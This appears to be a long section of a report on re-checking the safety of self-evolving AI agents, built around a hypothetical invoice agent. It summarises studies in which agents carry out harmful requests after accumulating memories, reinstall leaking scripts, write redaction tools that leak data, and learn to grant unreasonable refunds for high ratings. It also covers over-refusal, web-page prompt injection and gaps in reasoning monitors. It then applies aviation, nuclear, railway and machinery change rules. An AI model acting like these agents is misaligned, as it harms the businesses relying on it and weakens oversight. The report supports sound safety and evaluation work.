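In the cases with past ratings, the researchers deliberately wrote misleading memories. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents that had gathered experience only from harmless tasks, either browsing websites or doing simulated household chores. The agents then faced harmful requests, and the researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of these requests that the agent carries out.

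It rose for all seven models on all three sets of tests. On harmful browser tasks, for example, it went from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increases on the browser tasks ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points, and those on the other two sets were mostly smaller.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a longer prompt had caused the increase by distracting the model. They replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on the browser tasks was then 38%, close to its original 37%, compared with 51% when it had built up memories. So the content of the memories caused most of the increase. The memories were records of getting things done, and they seem to have made the agents more likely to act when they should have refused.

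In some cases, the agent completed a harmful task because its memory supplied the correct output format, not because it had become more willing. It had previously failed the same task only because of a formatting error. These cases made up 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe household cases, depending on the model. An evaluator might have mistaken the earlier failures for caution.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, found much less harm from harmless experience. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all running the same model, with several methods for writing skills. Every task began in a fresh environment, and only the skills carried over. In the main experiment, an attacker supplied some of the tasks. For instance, a user asks for a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address and has the agent save it as the team's standard. Later,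 someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the leaking script again. Of 21 combinations of agent and method, 15 did such harm in a new session of harmless tasks, and the average rate of harm was 13.1%. When they replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average fell to 1.5%.

The two results are compatible because Zhao and colleagues tested their agents with harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues used harmless ones. Harmless experience can make an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests while rarely making it do harm unprompted. The experiments with harmful requests are the relevant ones for the claim that the invoice agent refuses fraudulent requests.

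The 1.5% may also combine very different rates for different agents. In two set-ups that Mao and colleagues studied more closely, the rate averaged 16.0% with no malicious tasks. The figures would agree if almost all the harm in the harmless-only comparison came from those two set-ups.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm on everyday requests by running personal assistants in pairs. In each pair, one assistant could update its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback, and the other stayed fixed. The changing assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the fixed ones failed none. This gap does not measure how common such failures are, because the researchers searched for tests that the fixed assistant would pass and the changing one would fail.

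The count of every test tried during the search is more informative. The changing assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and the fixed ones failed 833 (24.2%). In 514 cases only the changing assistant failed, and in 242 only the fixed one did, so the updates made safety worse on balance but also prevented a fair number of failures.

In the searched tests, assistants that changed their tools and skills failed most often, in 134 of 240 tests. Those that changed their instructions failed 93, and those that changed their memory failed 89. One assistant wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only if the caller asked it to. An assistant can use such a tool for an ordinary purpose, with no sign of bad judgement, and still leak the data.

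### Gradual and sudden losses of safety

The timing of a decline in safety matters as much as its size, because it determines whether regular testing will catch the problem in time. Shao and colleagues tracked two cases. In one, small language models changed their own parameters by training for 200 steps on programming tasks they had invented. The share of safe answers, measured every ten steps, drifted downwards throughout.

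In the other case, a customer-service agent with a fixed model kept a memory through 100 rounds of simulated conversations and answered ten test queries every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until it collapsed around round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

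Testing at fixed intervals works reasonably well when safety declines gradually. If the share of safe answers falls by one percentage point a month, a quarterly test will show a loss of about three points, provided the test is large enough to detect a change that small. The developer can set the interval according to how much loss is tolerable.

When an agent's safety can collapse suddenly, passing one check is very weak evidence that it will stay safe in the following weeks. The service agent would have passed at round 50. If the damaging event is equally likely to happen at any time, the agent is unsafe for an average of half the testing interval before the next check, or about six and a half weeks with quarterly tests. More frequent tests shorten that period. To avoid it altogether, someone would have to check memories as the agent writes them, for example by reviewing any new entry that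 records a rewarded exception to the rules.

Other experiments found that most of the loss of safety came early. Zhao and colleagues tested household agents every 20 steps and found that attack success rose sharply at first and then levelled off, with no model returning to its starting point. In runs of more than 800 steps, however, safety kept declining. In the two set-ups that Mao and colleagues studied closely, harm in the new session rose from 16.0% to 35.3% after the first three malicious tasks, but only to 41.3% after nine.

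A company that waits three months before its first check could miss all of such a rise. If it then compares each check only with the one before, it will see a stable rate and conclude that nothing is wrong. It has to compare each check with the baseline, and it should run the first check soon after the agent starts keeping what it learns.

The evidence for a sudden collapse is limited to one model in one simulated service job, with ten queries at each check. An agent that passes all ten could still have a true failure rate as high as about 25%, so a slow deterioration before round 60 might have gone unnoticed. The gradual decline came from retraining the model, which an agent like the invoice agent never does. For an agent that keeps only memories and tools, early or sudden losses are probably the more relevant risk.

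### Experience that made agents safer

Liu and colleagues also tested agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for assistants that run on the user's computer. The agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own core instructions in response to what they read. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid commands in web pages.

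The attacks succeeded less often against all four models. The number that succeeded was 10 instead of 16 for Qwen3-32B and 4 instead of 7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. It was only one lower for each of the other two models, which could easily be chance. The agents probably became more suspicious because they had been reading security warnings, as 34 of the 100 most popular posts on the site discussed safety awareness. Agents elsewhere became readier to act after learning from records of finished tasks.

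Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they gave an agent memories of refusing harmful requests. These memories limited the rise in attack success, even when the agent also had memories of carrying out harmful tasks. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often.

### How much the tested remedies recover

Simple reminders are easy to add but unreliable. When Liu and colleagues warned ten of the models they tested that self-made and downloaded tools might be unsafe, the average unsafe rate in the tool experiment fell from 43% to 35%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 56% to 16%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 40%, and Kimi K2's rose from 40% to 52%. A warning about memories eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales but left its unsafe rate in customer service at 100%.

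Checking the stored skills themselves worked better. Mao and colleagues built a system that examines each skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent retrieves it. On OpenClaw, the system reduced the harm rate in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed there from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a version designed to preserve the useful parts of a skill, the harm rate was 5.3% and the agent completed 52.0% of the harmless tasks.

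Das and colleagues monitored the agent's written reasoning for signs of risk. This caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that came from tools and skills. If the fault is inside a tool's code, the reasoning that leads the agent to call it may look normal, so someone also has to inspect the tool or its output.

It is also unclear how long these repairs last. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) drew on 683 papers and found little evidence about what happens when a repaired agent starts learning again.

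### How far the experiments resemble agents in use

The percentages from these experiments are poor estimates of how often a deployed agent would cause harm. None of the experiments followed an agent through months of work for a real company. The OpenClaw test came closest, with a working product on a live website, but it lasted two days. Many of the others used openly harmful requests, which an invoice agent may seldom receive, or chose cases because they were likely to go wrong. A company can also add safeguards, such as requiring a person to click to approve an action, that stop an unsafe decision from taking effect.

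These studies are better evidence about the direction of change, since their comparisons hold the model fixed and change only what it has stored. Even there, most of the verdicts come from other language models. To check such verdicts, Mao and colleagues had three people label 450 of their recorded tasks. A second judge model agreed with the majority label on 93.6% of them, about as often as the people agreed with each other. This supports using model judges for their tasks but does not validate the judges in the other studies.

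Many of the tested models are also old now. Das and colleagues tested one of the more recent ones, GPT-5.6 Luna, which failed 72 of its 240 searched tests, the fewest of their three models. Newer models may be less affected, but the uneven results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a reason to test them before assuming so.

The company could easily apply the paired method from these experiments to the invoice agent by giving it the forged invoices from January several times with its June memories and tools, and several times with an empty store. If the agent accepts more forgeries with the full store, something in the store is responsible, and the January result no longer supports the claim that the agent refuses fraudulent requests.

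## Change impact analysis: finding the evidence a change affects

Repeating every January test each time the invoice agent keeps a new tool would mostly confirm old results. Developers of aircraft software have the same problem with updates, and they solve it with change impact analysis. They trace and document every part, requirement and piece of evidence that a change could affect, then repeat the affected tests and keep the other results.

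### What developers of aircraft software write down

Most of these developers follow DO-178C, a standard from the industry body RTCA. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how to apply the standard to software the FAA has already approved. Before modifying such software, the developer works out how far the change extends, what it affects, and which checks will show that the software still does its job.

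A companion document, the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (AC 00-69, 2017), lists what the analysis should contain. The FAA presents it as best practice, not official guidance. The analysis starts from the released baseline the developer will build on. The developer then summarises the changes and their impact, and lists any new functions and the reported problems that the update should fix. For the invoice agent, the baseline is the January version, and the new functions include posting files to websites and exporting the ledger. If nobody kept a copy of the January agent, the company can't complete the first step.

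The developer then checks eight items for changes. Most have a rough equivalent in an agent.

| Item to check | In aircraft software | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Software level | How serious a failure could be, which determines how much assurance the software needs | The largest payment the agent may prepare |
| Development or verification environment | The systems on which engineers write and test the software | The test accounts the evaluators used |
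| Software processes | Procedures for writing and checking software | The steps by which the agent writes and keeps a tool |
| Tools | Programs that help engineers build or test the software | The model, when it writes a tool |
| Processor, other hardware and their interfaces | The computer that runs the software | The machines that run the model and the tools |
| Configuration data | Settings, especially those that switch functions on or off | Accounts and permissions |
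| Interfaces, inputs and outputs | What the software exchanges with other parts | Files and messages that pass between tools |
| Requirements, design, architecture and code | The software itself | The safety claims, the harness and the tools' code |

For each changed item, the developer describes the effect of the change and the work needed to keep the software safe. Tools 18 and 23 would each appear twice, once as new code and once under configuration data, because each came with a new permission. A company that compared only the tools' code would miss both permissions.

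The last item also includes parts that the change affects even though the developer did not alter them. These parts will not appear in a list of new files. The Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade group, calls them "affected areas" in its *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Change Impact Assessment and Affected areas Recommendations Report* (2022).

### What the FAA's older order contained

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (Order 8110.49, 2003) went into much more detail, naming ten analyses. In traceability analysis, the developer follows a change through the requirements, design and code to the tests, then identifies which tests to repeat and which new ones to write. Other analyses follow the flow of data and control between components, or check how much memory and processor time remain. The last covers partitioning, the barriers that stop one part of the software from disturbing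 another.

The order also gave numerical examples of changes that could harm safety, such as one that left less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processing time to spare. Other examples included changes to crew procedures, the pilot's workload, and the information the crew uses to make flight decisions. An update could therefore be a safety concern even if it gave the aircraft no new abilities.

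Software keeps its earlier approval if the developer hasn't changed it and the analyses show it is unaffected. For older systems, the order also described a lighter check for parts that are affected but unchanged. The developer tests these parts' connections and affected functions, but doesn't have to measure again how thoroughly the tests exercise the parts' internal logic.

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) deleted all these chapters, explaining that the FAA had either covered the topics in its two 2017 documents or removed them. AC 00-69 has neither the numerical margins nor the examples about crews. The individual analyses remain in practice, since the FAA still refers developers to those in DO-178C. But a company whose main safeguard is a person clicking a button would benefit from reading the 2003 text, because the newer list makes it easy to overlook changes in what that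 person sees and does.

### Data coupling and control coupling

Engineers find the parts a change affects by looking for data coupling and control coupling between components. Data coupling means that a component depends on data it does not exclusively control. Control coupling is the way, or the degree to which, one component influences the execution of another. Both definitions come from a position paper by aviation authorities, as quoted by Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools.

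Suppose tool 23 writes the ledger to a folder, and tool 18 posts files from that folder. The two tools are then data-coupled, even though neither tool's code mentions the other. Tool 31 is control-coupled to the payment approval step because it holds payments until it has fifty, then calls the step once.

Chilenski and Kurtz turned these definitions into a procedure in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 2 Handbook* (2007), which they wrote at Boeing for the FAA. Developers list every dependency between components, including the order and timing in which the components must run. For each dependency, they identify a test or review that covers it, or justify having none. The tests should show that the intended interactions occur and help to show that unintended ones do not.

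Rapita Systems points out that couplings become visible only when the components run together. An agent that tests each new tool in a separate folder, like the quantum chemistry system described earlier, can't find couplings through those tests.

### Returning to an earlier phase of the work

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, takes a similar approach in industry. It divides the work on safety software into phases, from writing the requirements through design and coding to testing the complete system. The impact analysis determines which phase the developer must return to. exida's *So What's an Impact Analysis?* advises going back to the earliest phase the change applies to. Fixing a coding mistake may only require going back to coding, but fixing a mistaken requirement means going back to the requirements and checking everything that depends on them.

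If the invoice agent's tool 7 had a bug, the company would have to go back to coding. With tools 31 and 18, it has to go back to the requirements, because each tool raises a question that testing can't settle. For tool 31, the company has to define what it means for a person to "review" a payment, which nobody has done. For tool 18, it has to decide whether order confirmations may leave when other data may not.

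Readers of the standard disagree about which changes require a return to an earlier phase. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, applies the rule in its guide for assessors to modifications that affect functional safety, the safety that depends on the system working correctly. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues apply it to all changes in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* The narrower reading would save an agent's operator a lot of work, but the operator would still have to analyse every new tool, at least briefly, to find out which affect safety.

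Myklebust and colleagues also found that the standards require an impact analysis without explaining how to do one. In their experience, poor reports have delayed products by months or even years. They consider traceability records essential, because the analysis is extremely difficult and costly without them. An agent could write such a record for each tool, stating what the tool reads, writes and calls. The company should compare these records with logs of what the tools do, since a side effect that the model overlooks in its code will probably be missing from the record too.

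### Tracing the invoice agent's tools to its safety claims

A tool affects a claim by changing something the claim assumes, so the company first has to write down the assumptions behind its January evidence:

- The claim that data cannot leave assumes that no tool can send a file outside the company.
- The claim that a person reviews every payment assumes that no payment goes out without a click, and that the person looks at one payment before each click.
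- The claim that the agent refuses fraudulent requests assumes that it judges invoices with the same information, memories and instructions as in the test.

Tool 18 contradicts the assumption about sending files, and its coupling with tool 23 adds the ledger to what could leave.

The earlier inspection missed a link between tool 7 and the claim about refusals. In January, the agent read each invoice in full. If it now reads tool 7's summary instead, its decision about fraud depends on what the summary includes. The summary could leave out an altered account number that would have revealed a forgery. This affects the claim even if tool 7 has no security flaw and the model is as cautious as before.

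Tool 31 gives the agent no new reach, so an evaluator who looked only for new capabilities would approve it.

Tracing, by contrast, shows that the approval step is affected even though its code is the same, because tool 31 changes how the agent calls it. The person now sees fifty payments at once instead of one, which contradicts the assumption that they look at one payment before each click. The January logs therefore no longer support the claim that a person reviews every payment, only the weaker claim that a person clicks before every payment goes out.

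The manager who said that nothing had changed could still be right, because people may check a batch of fifty payments as carefully as fifty single ones. The company can test this without first agreeing on a definition of "review". It could hide known forgeries in batches and compare how many the reviewers catch with how many they catch when they see payments one at a time. An easier first check is to measure the time before each click. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each payment in January, the same care would take 25 minutes for a batch of fifty, so a click after two minutes would be strong evidence that the review has become weaker.

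Tool 31 might be only a few lines long, but that is no reason to skip the analysis. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), the last edition before the deletions, ruled out using the number of lines of code to decide that a change is minor.

### Which January results can stand

With the links written down, the company can decide what to do with each result.

| January result | What has changed | What to do |
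|---|---|---|
| None of the ten original tools can send a file outside | Nothing, if the tools and their permissions are identical | Keep the result |
| No tool the agent has can send a file outside | Tools 18 and 23 and their permissions | Inspect all fifty tools together |
| No payment goes out without a click | Tool 31 calls the approval step in batches | Repeat the test with batches |
| A person looks at each payment before clicking | Tool 31 shows fifty payments at once | Test reviewers with forgeries hidden in batches |
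| The agent rejects forged invoices | Tool 7 and the stored memories | Repeat the test with the June agent |

Only the inspection of the ten original tools can be reused, and only after checking that their files are unchanged, since some agents rewrite tools without renaming them. The FAA's 2003 order set further conditions for reusing old results, including that the software receive an equivalent range of inputs and serve the same operational purpose. A January tool that now processes ledger exports as well as invoices would fail the input condition, even if its code were identical.

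The company may also switch off tool 31 instead of testing it. If nothing else has changed the approval step, the January logs apply again to new payments, but they still don't cover the batches that people approved while the tool was on.

Testing only the affected parts may not be enough. The 61508 Association expects a modification procedure to cover new tests of the complete system, among other checks. For the invoice agent, that could mean processing a sample of invoices from arrival to payment, which might reveal a link nobody wrote down.

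### Whether any part of an agent is unaffected

Impact analysis saves work only if engineers can show that a change leaves some parts unaffected. In conventional software, they can often do this by reading the code, because it determines which components call each other and what data passes between them. In an agent, the model chooses which tools to call after reading its instructions, memories, tool descriptions and earlier results together. With fifty tools, the output of any one can influence a call to any of the other 49, which gives 2,450 possible links. Engineers can't rule these out by reading the tools' code. Logs show which links the agent has used so far, but it may use others later.

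If a tool seems irrelevant to a claim, that is also only weak evidence that the tool doesn't affect it. In the experiment mentioned earlier, harmless skills made some previously safe runs unsafe.

Aircraft software has a limited version of this problem. Some programs choose which of several pieces of code to run only when they reach the call. Chilenski and Kurtz wrote in 2007 that researchers had no definitive answer to how to verify such programs, and offered their own method only as an interim solution. The method also assumes that any substitute code behaves like the original as far as the caller can tell. When an agent rewrites one of its tools, the new version may behave differently. Developers of aircraft software can restrict these run-time choices, but restricting an agent's choices would remove much of its usefulness.

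Change impact analysis is useful only if a new tool leaves some claims unaffected. Claims about what the agent *cannot* do can meet this condition when they rest on limits outside the model, which hold whichever tool it chooses. But nearly every new tool affects claims about what the agent *will* do, such as refusing fraudulent requests, because they depend on everything the model reads.

### Partitioning, permissions and sandboxes

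Aircraft designers faced a similar difficulty when they put several functions on shared computers, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics. RTCA published its guidance on these systems, DO-297, in 2005. Designers partition the computer so that each function has its own memory, which the others cannot overwrite, and its own share of processor time, which they cannot use up. If the partitions work, an engineer can change one function without tracing every way its code might disturb the others. An annex to the draft software part of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), includes the same two kinds of separation, in space and in time.

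The equivalent for an agent is to divide its permissions between sandboxes, which are isolated environments with limited access to files and networks. The company could run the ledger work in a sandbox that can read the ledger but has no outside connection. A separate agent in another sandbox would hold the website account and have access only to order confirmations. The operating system and the network must enforce this partition, because a model could upload the ledger despite an instruction not to.

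The evaluators would then test the barrier by trying to reach a website from the ledger sandbox and to read the ledger from the other sandbox. As long as the barrier holds, neither agent can create a route from the ledger to a website by writing a new tool, so the company doesn't have to inspect every tool for such a route. It still has to repeat the analysis whenever someone changes a permission or moves files between the sandboxes. Under this rule, the April request for read access would have prompted a check before tool 23 could use that access.

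The barrier fails if the two agents share a memory store. The ledger agent might save a note with a supplier's balance and bank details, and the uploading agent might later copy it into a web form. Separate memories would prevent this, but each agent could then no longer learn from the other's experience. Alternatively, a fixed program outside both agents could check every note before the other agent can read it.

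Shared instructions can change how both agents behave even if no ledger data crosses the barrier. If both load the same saved advice to finish tasks quickly and avoid bothering staff, both may become less likely to question a suspicious request. Separating permissions still supports the claim that the ledger cannot leave, but it does not ensure that the January finding about refusals still holds. The company would have to repeat the forged-invoice test after lasting changes to what either agent reads, but not after every small change.

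Sandboxes would not have stopped tool 31 either, because it uses only permissions the agent already had. It uses up the reviewer's attention, much as a badly behaved program could use up processor time on a shared computer. The company could protect that attention by having the payment system, which the agent cannot modify, accept only one payment per click. Tool 31 could still group payments for display but could no longer get fifty of them approved at once.

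## Deciding whether a single change is significant

Change impact analysis tells the invoice company which January results a new tool affects. The company must then decide whether it can accept the tool on its own authority or has to go back to the evaluators. A change is significant if it is large enough, under a stated test, that the old approval no longer covers it. Chemical plants, nuclear plants, railways and machinery makers all have rules for judging one change at a time, and these rules can give different verdicts on the same tool. (Aviation also sorts changes into classes, but pays more attention to their combined effect.)

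### Flixborough and replacement in kind

In March 1974, staff at a chemical works near the English village of Flixborough found a crack in one of six reactors in a row. They removed the reactor and joined its neighbours with a temporary pipe to keep production going. The pipe had bends in it, because the two openings were at different heights, and flexible bellows at both ends. Nobody calculated the forces on it. The post of works engineer was vacant, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. On 1 June the pipe gave way, and the escaping cloud of cyclohexane exploded and killed 28 people.

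The pipe only had to carry the same liquid to the next reactor, so someone looking for new functions would have found none. The official inquiry concluded that companies should design, build and test modifications to the same standard as the original plant.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) introduced a similar legal duty in 1992. Its rule on management of change, 1910.119(l), applies to processes that involve large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Before making even a temporary change to the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider the technical basis for it, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last, and who has to authorise it. The employer decides whether to go ahead and does not need OSHA's approval.

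The exemption covers a replacement in kind, meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A fitter can swap a worn valve for another of the same specification without a review. When an agent rewrites one of its tools, the company can call the new version a replacement in kind only if it has a specification that the new version meets. This is harder to establish with software. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020), from the US nuclear industry's trade group, warns that a new digital device may not be equivalent to the old one, because its response times and failure modes may differ.

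Under OSHA's rule, staff don't have to guess in advance whether a change is important enough to review, a judgment the staff at Flixborough got wrong. For the invoice agent, however, the rule would require forty reviews in five months, and it doesn't help decide which of the forty changes should go to the evaluators.

### Screening a change at a nuclear plant

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) sets out which changes the operator of a US nuclear plant can make without approval from the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator assesses each change against the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents its engineers have analysed. The operator always needs approval for a change that requires amending the technical specifications in the plant's licence.

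For other changes, the operator begins with a quick screening. Under the rule, a "change" is an addition, modification or removal that affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a guide for the agency's inspectors, explains that the operator can stop at screening if the change has no effect on any of these or only a beneficial one. An operator who cannot rule out an adverse effect must do a full evaluation. A change is adverse if it reduces the capability, performance or reliability of any part, including one the operator did not alter. The guide warns that a word search of the safety report may miss such indirect effects.

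Software can pass the screening even if it is new. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, a simple device with few functions can pass if engineers designed it well, can test it comprehensively and have long experience with it. But most digital changes to duplicated safety systems are adverse, because the same software fault could disable both copies. A tool that an agent makes for itself may be simple and easy to test, but it has no operating history when the agent first keeps it.

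The institute's list of possible adverse changes also includes replacing instantaneous readings with time-averaged ones. An accurate average can hide the one value that mattered, and tool 7's summaries can do the same.

### The eight criteria for going to the regulator

If a change does not pass the screening, the operator compares it with eight criteria. If the change meets any one of them, the operator needs the NRC's approval before making it.

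| The change would... | A comparable change to the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent | The company pays forged invoices more often |
| Make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely | Reviewers miss more false payments |
| Make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse | Each forged invoice costs more |
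| Make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse | Each mistaken approval costs more |
| Create the possibility of a different type of accident | The agent becomes able to send files outside the company |
| Create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result | One mistaken click releases a whole batch of payments |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Staff raise the largest payment the agent may prepare |
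| Depart from the method of evaluation used to show that the plant was safe | The company grades the forged-invoice test more leniently |

The operator has to consider each criterion separately. As the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains, a reduction in an accident's consequences cannot offset an increase in its likelihood. The operator also cannot avoid a review of one change by bundling it with an unrelated change that improves safety.

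For radiation doses, an increase counts as minimal if it uses up at most ten percent of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. Suppose that in January one mistaken approval in the invoice system could cost €10,000, and the company had agreed with its evaluators that €30,000 was the most it could accept. By the same formula, a new tool could raise the possible loss by up to €2,000 without the evaluators' approval. Tool 31 would need their approval because it would raise the possible loss to €500,000.

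Likelihoods are harder to judge. After the rule's last major revision, EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, pointed out that engineers had no agreed way to determine how likely software was to malfunction. There is also no agreed way to do this for agents, whose failure rates depend on the model, the harness and the stored tools together. The criteria about possibilities are therefore especially useful, because a reviewer can often see that a tool allows something new long before anyone can estimate how often it will happen.

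An accident is of a different type if the safety report never considered it. The January evaluators had no reason to examine how a file might reach the wrong supplier, since none of the ten tools could send one. A malfunction with a different result may involve a familiar part, but its failure now has a different consequence. In January, a reviewer who clicked by mistake approved one payment.

Even these two criteria leave some room for estimates of likelihood. The Nuclear Energy Institute allows an operator to treat a shared software fault as creating no new possibility if the fault is much less likely than the failures in the safety report. It does not allow this kind of assessment for the systems that shut down a reactor in an emergency. A company that adopted the idea would have to decide which of its safeguards to treat just as strictly, and the payment approval step seems an obvious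 choice.

The last criterion limits changes to the method the operator originally used to show that the plant was safe. The operator may alter part of that method only if the results stay essentially the same or become more conservative. It may switch to another method only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has approved that method for the same use. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the agency chose this wording in 1999 to keep oversight of the safety margins behind its licensing decisions. Its staff had warned in 1997 against comparing results from two different methods. To judge a change, the operator must analyse the plant before and after it with the same valid method.

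An AI company can easily mistake a change in grading for a change in the agent. Suppose people graded the invoice agent's answers in January and a language model grades them in June. If the June agent appears to reject more forgeries, the improvement may come from the new grader. The company can check by running the June test on both versions of the agent, if it kept a copy of the January one.

The criterion may also lead operators to keep an outdated method to avoid a licence amendment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore proposed to let operators change methods under an approved programme for checking their computer models. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July, with comments due by the end of August. Operators could also use numerical estimates of reactor risk for the criteria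 on accident frequency and malfunction likelihood. The criteria on new accidents and different results would not change. AI evaluation methods change much faster than reactor models, so it seems sensible for agents as well to approve a process for changing methods instead of approving each new test.

### The six railway criteria

European railways use a more flexible test. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) puts the decision in the hands of the proposer, the organisation that wants to make the change. If the change has no effect on safety, the proposer can stop there. Otherwise, the proposer uses expert judgement to assess its significance against six criteria:

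- **Consequence of failure:** the credible worst case if the changed system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside that system.
- **Novelty:** whatever is new to the railway sector or to the organisation making the change.
- **Complexity:** how complicated the change is.
- **Monitoring:** whether the proposer will be unable to observe the change throughout the system's life and step in when necessary.
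- **Reversibility:** whether the proposer will be unable to return to the earlier system.
- **Additionality:** how significant the change is together with recent safety-related changes that the proposer judged not significant.

If the assessment finds that the change is not significant, the proposer applies its own safety method and records the reasons for that finding. If the change is significant, the proposer must follow the regulation's full risk-management process, and an independent body assesses the work. For some significant changes, such as those that require a new vehicle authorisation, the national safety authority must also act.

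The regulation gives no weights or thresholds for the six criteria. This suits a sector where changes range from new timetables to new signalling systems, but two competent teams can reach different verdicts on the same change. The proposer also has an interest in the cheaper verdict. US nuclear operators have the same conflict of interest, but they must explain in writing why a change meets none of the eight criteria, and report their changes to the NRC at least every two years.

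### Tools 7, 18 and 31 under both tests

For the invoice agent, a railway assessor might fill in the criteria like this.

| Criterion | Tool 7 (summaries) | Tool 18 (uploads) | Tool 31 (batches of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible failure | The agent misses a forgery, which a reviewer may still catch | Confidential documents reach an outsider | One click approves fifty false payments |
| Novelty | Low | High, as the agent's first route out of the company | Moderate, since the company has not used batches before |
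| Complexity | Low | Low | Low |
| Monitoring | Staff can compare summaries with originals | Staff can log uploads, but cannot recall a file | Staff can time each click |
| Reversibility | Delete the tool | Close the account | Switch off the tool |
| Additionality | Little to add | Little to add | Tool 7 has already weakened the agent's own check |

Tool 18 is a significant change under the nuclear criteria because it creates a type of accident that the January evaluators had ruled out. The company's intention to upload only order confirmations makes no difference. A railway assessor would probably call the change significant too, because of the possible leak and because the tool is novel. But someone determined to keep the tool could point out that it is simple and that staff can close the account at any time.

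The nuclear and railway approaches give different results for tool 7. If the agent uses the summaries to judge invoices, the nuclear screening requires a full evaluation, because the company can't conclude that the fraud check is as good as before. The company would repeat the forged-invoice test, and if the agent did as well as in January, it could probably keep the tool without approval. A railway assessor can take into account that a person reviews every payment after the agent, so the change is likely to be judged not significant, and the company's ordinary procedures would then apply.

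Tool 31 needs approval under the nuclear rule because one mistaken click now has a different and much more serious result. It could pass the railway test if considered alone, because it is only a few lines long and staff can monitor it and switch it off.

Additionality should change that verdict. Tool 7 was acceptable because a careful reviewer checked the agent's work, and tool 31 makes the reviewer less careful. Together, the two tools weaken both of the company's defences against a forged invoice. An assessor would miss this by looking only at tool 31, or by reading the earlier verdict on tool 7 without its reasons.

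Under the nuclear rule, the operator must instead treat the safety report as if it already included every change since its last update. This would help with tools 18 and 23, because a reviewer in April would compare tool 23 with an agent that can already post files, and would see that the ledger could now leave the company.

But the moving reference point also lets small increases add up. If seven changes in a row each take the full ten percent allowance for doses, together they use up about half of the original margin (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%), and none of them needs approval on that ground.

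### Substantial modification of machinery

EU machinery law includes a consideration that neither of these tests has, which is whether the manufacturer foresaw the change. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), officially Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, a modification is substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

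1. Someone makes it, by physical or digital means, after the machine is on the market or in service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It calls for new protection. This means either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

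Whoever makes such a modification must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the EU's safety requirements. They don't have to repeat the tests for unaffected machines in the same assembly. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive, and most of the new rules apply from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

The regulation doesn't cover office software such as the invoice agent, but any similar rule for agents would share a problem with its definition of "substantial modification", which excludes changes the manufacturer foresaw. (The EU's AI Act also excludes planned changes.) A developer who sells an agent that writes tools has foreseen that it will write tools, and if that were enough, no tool would ever be a substantial modification. The regulation partly closes this gap by requiring the manufacturer's first risk assessment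 to address foreseen software updates and risks from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. For an agent, the reasonable reading is that the developer has foreseen a tool only if the assessment covered that kind of tool and its permissions.

The regulation is stricter about parts that protect people. If a safety component uses machine learning and its behaviour can evolve, the manufacturer must involve an independent assessment body in certifying it. The same applies when such a system is built into a machine. The manufacturer must also set limits on safety functions and prevent the machine, even while it is learning, from making changes to its own settings or rules that could create a hazard.

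An agent can also write its own safety components, such as the tool that removed sensitive details in the experiments by Das and colleagues. If the invoice agent wrote a forgery detector and the company came to rely on it, the machinery approach would require an outside assessment of the detector, even if it were small. Tools with no safety function could go through a lighter check.

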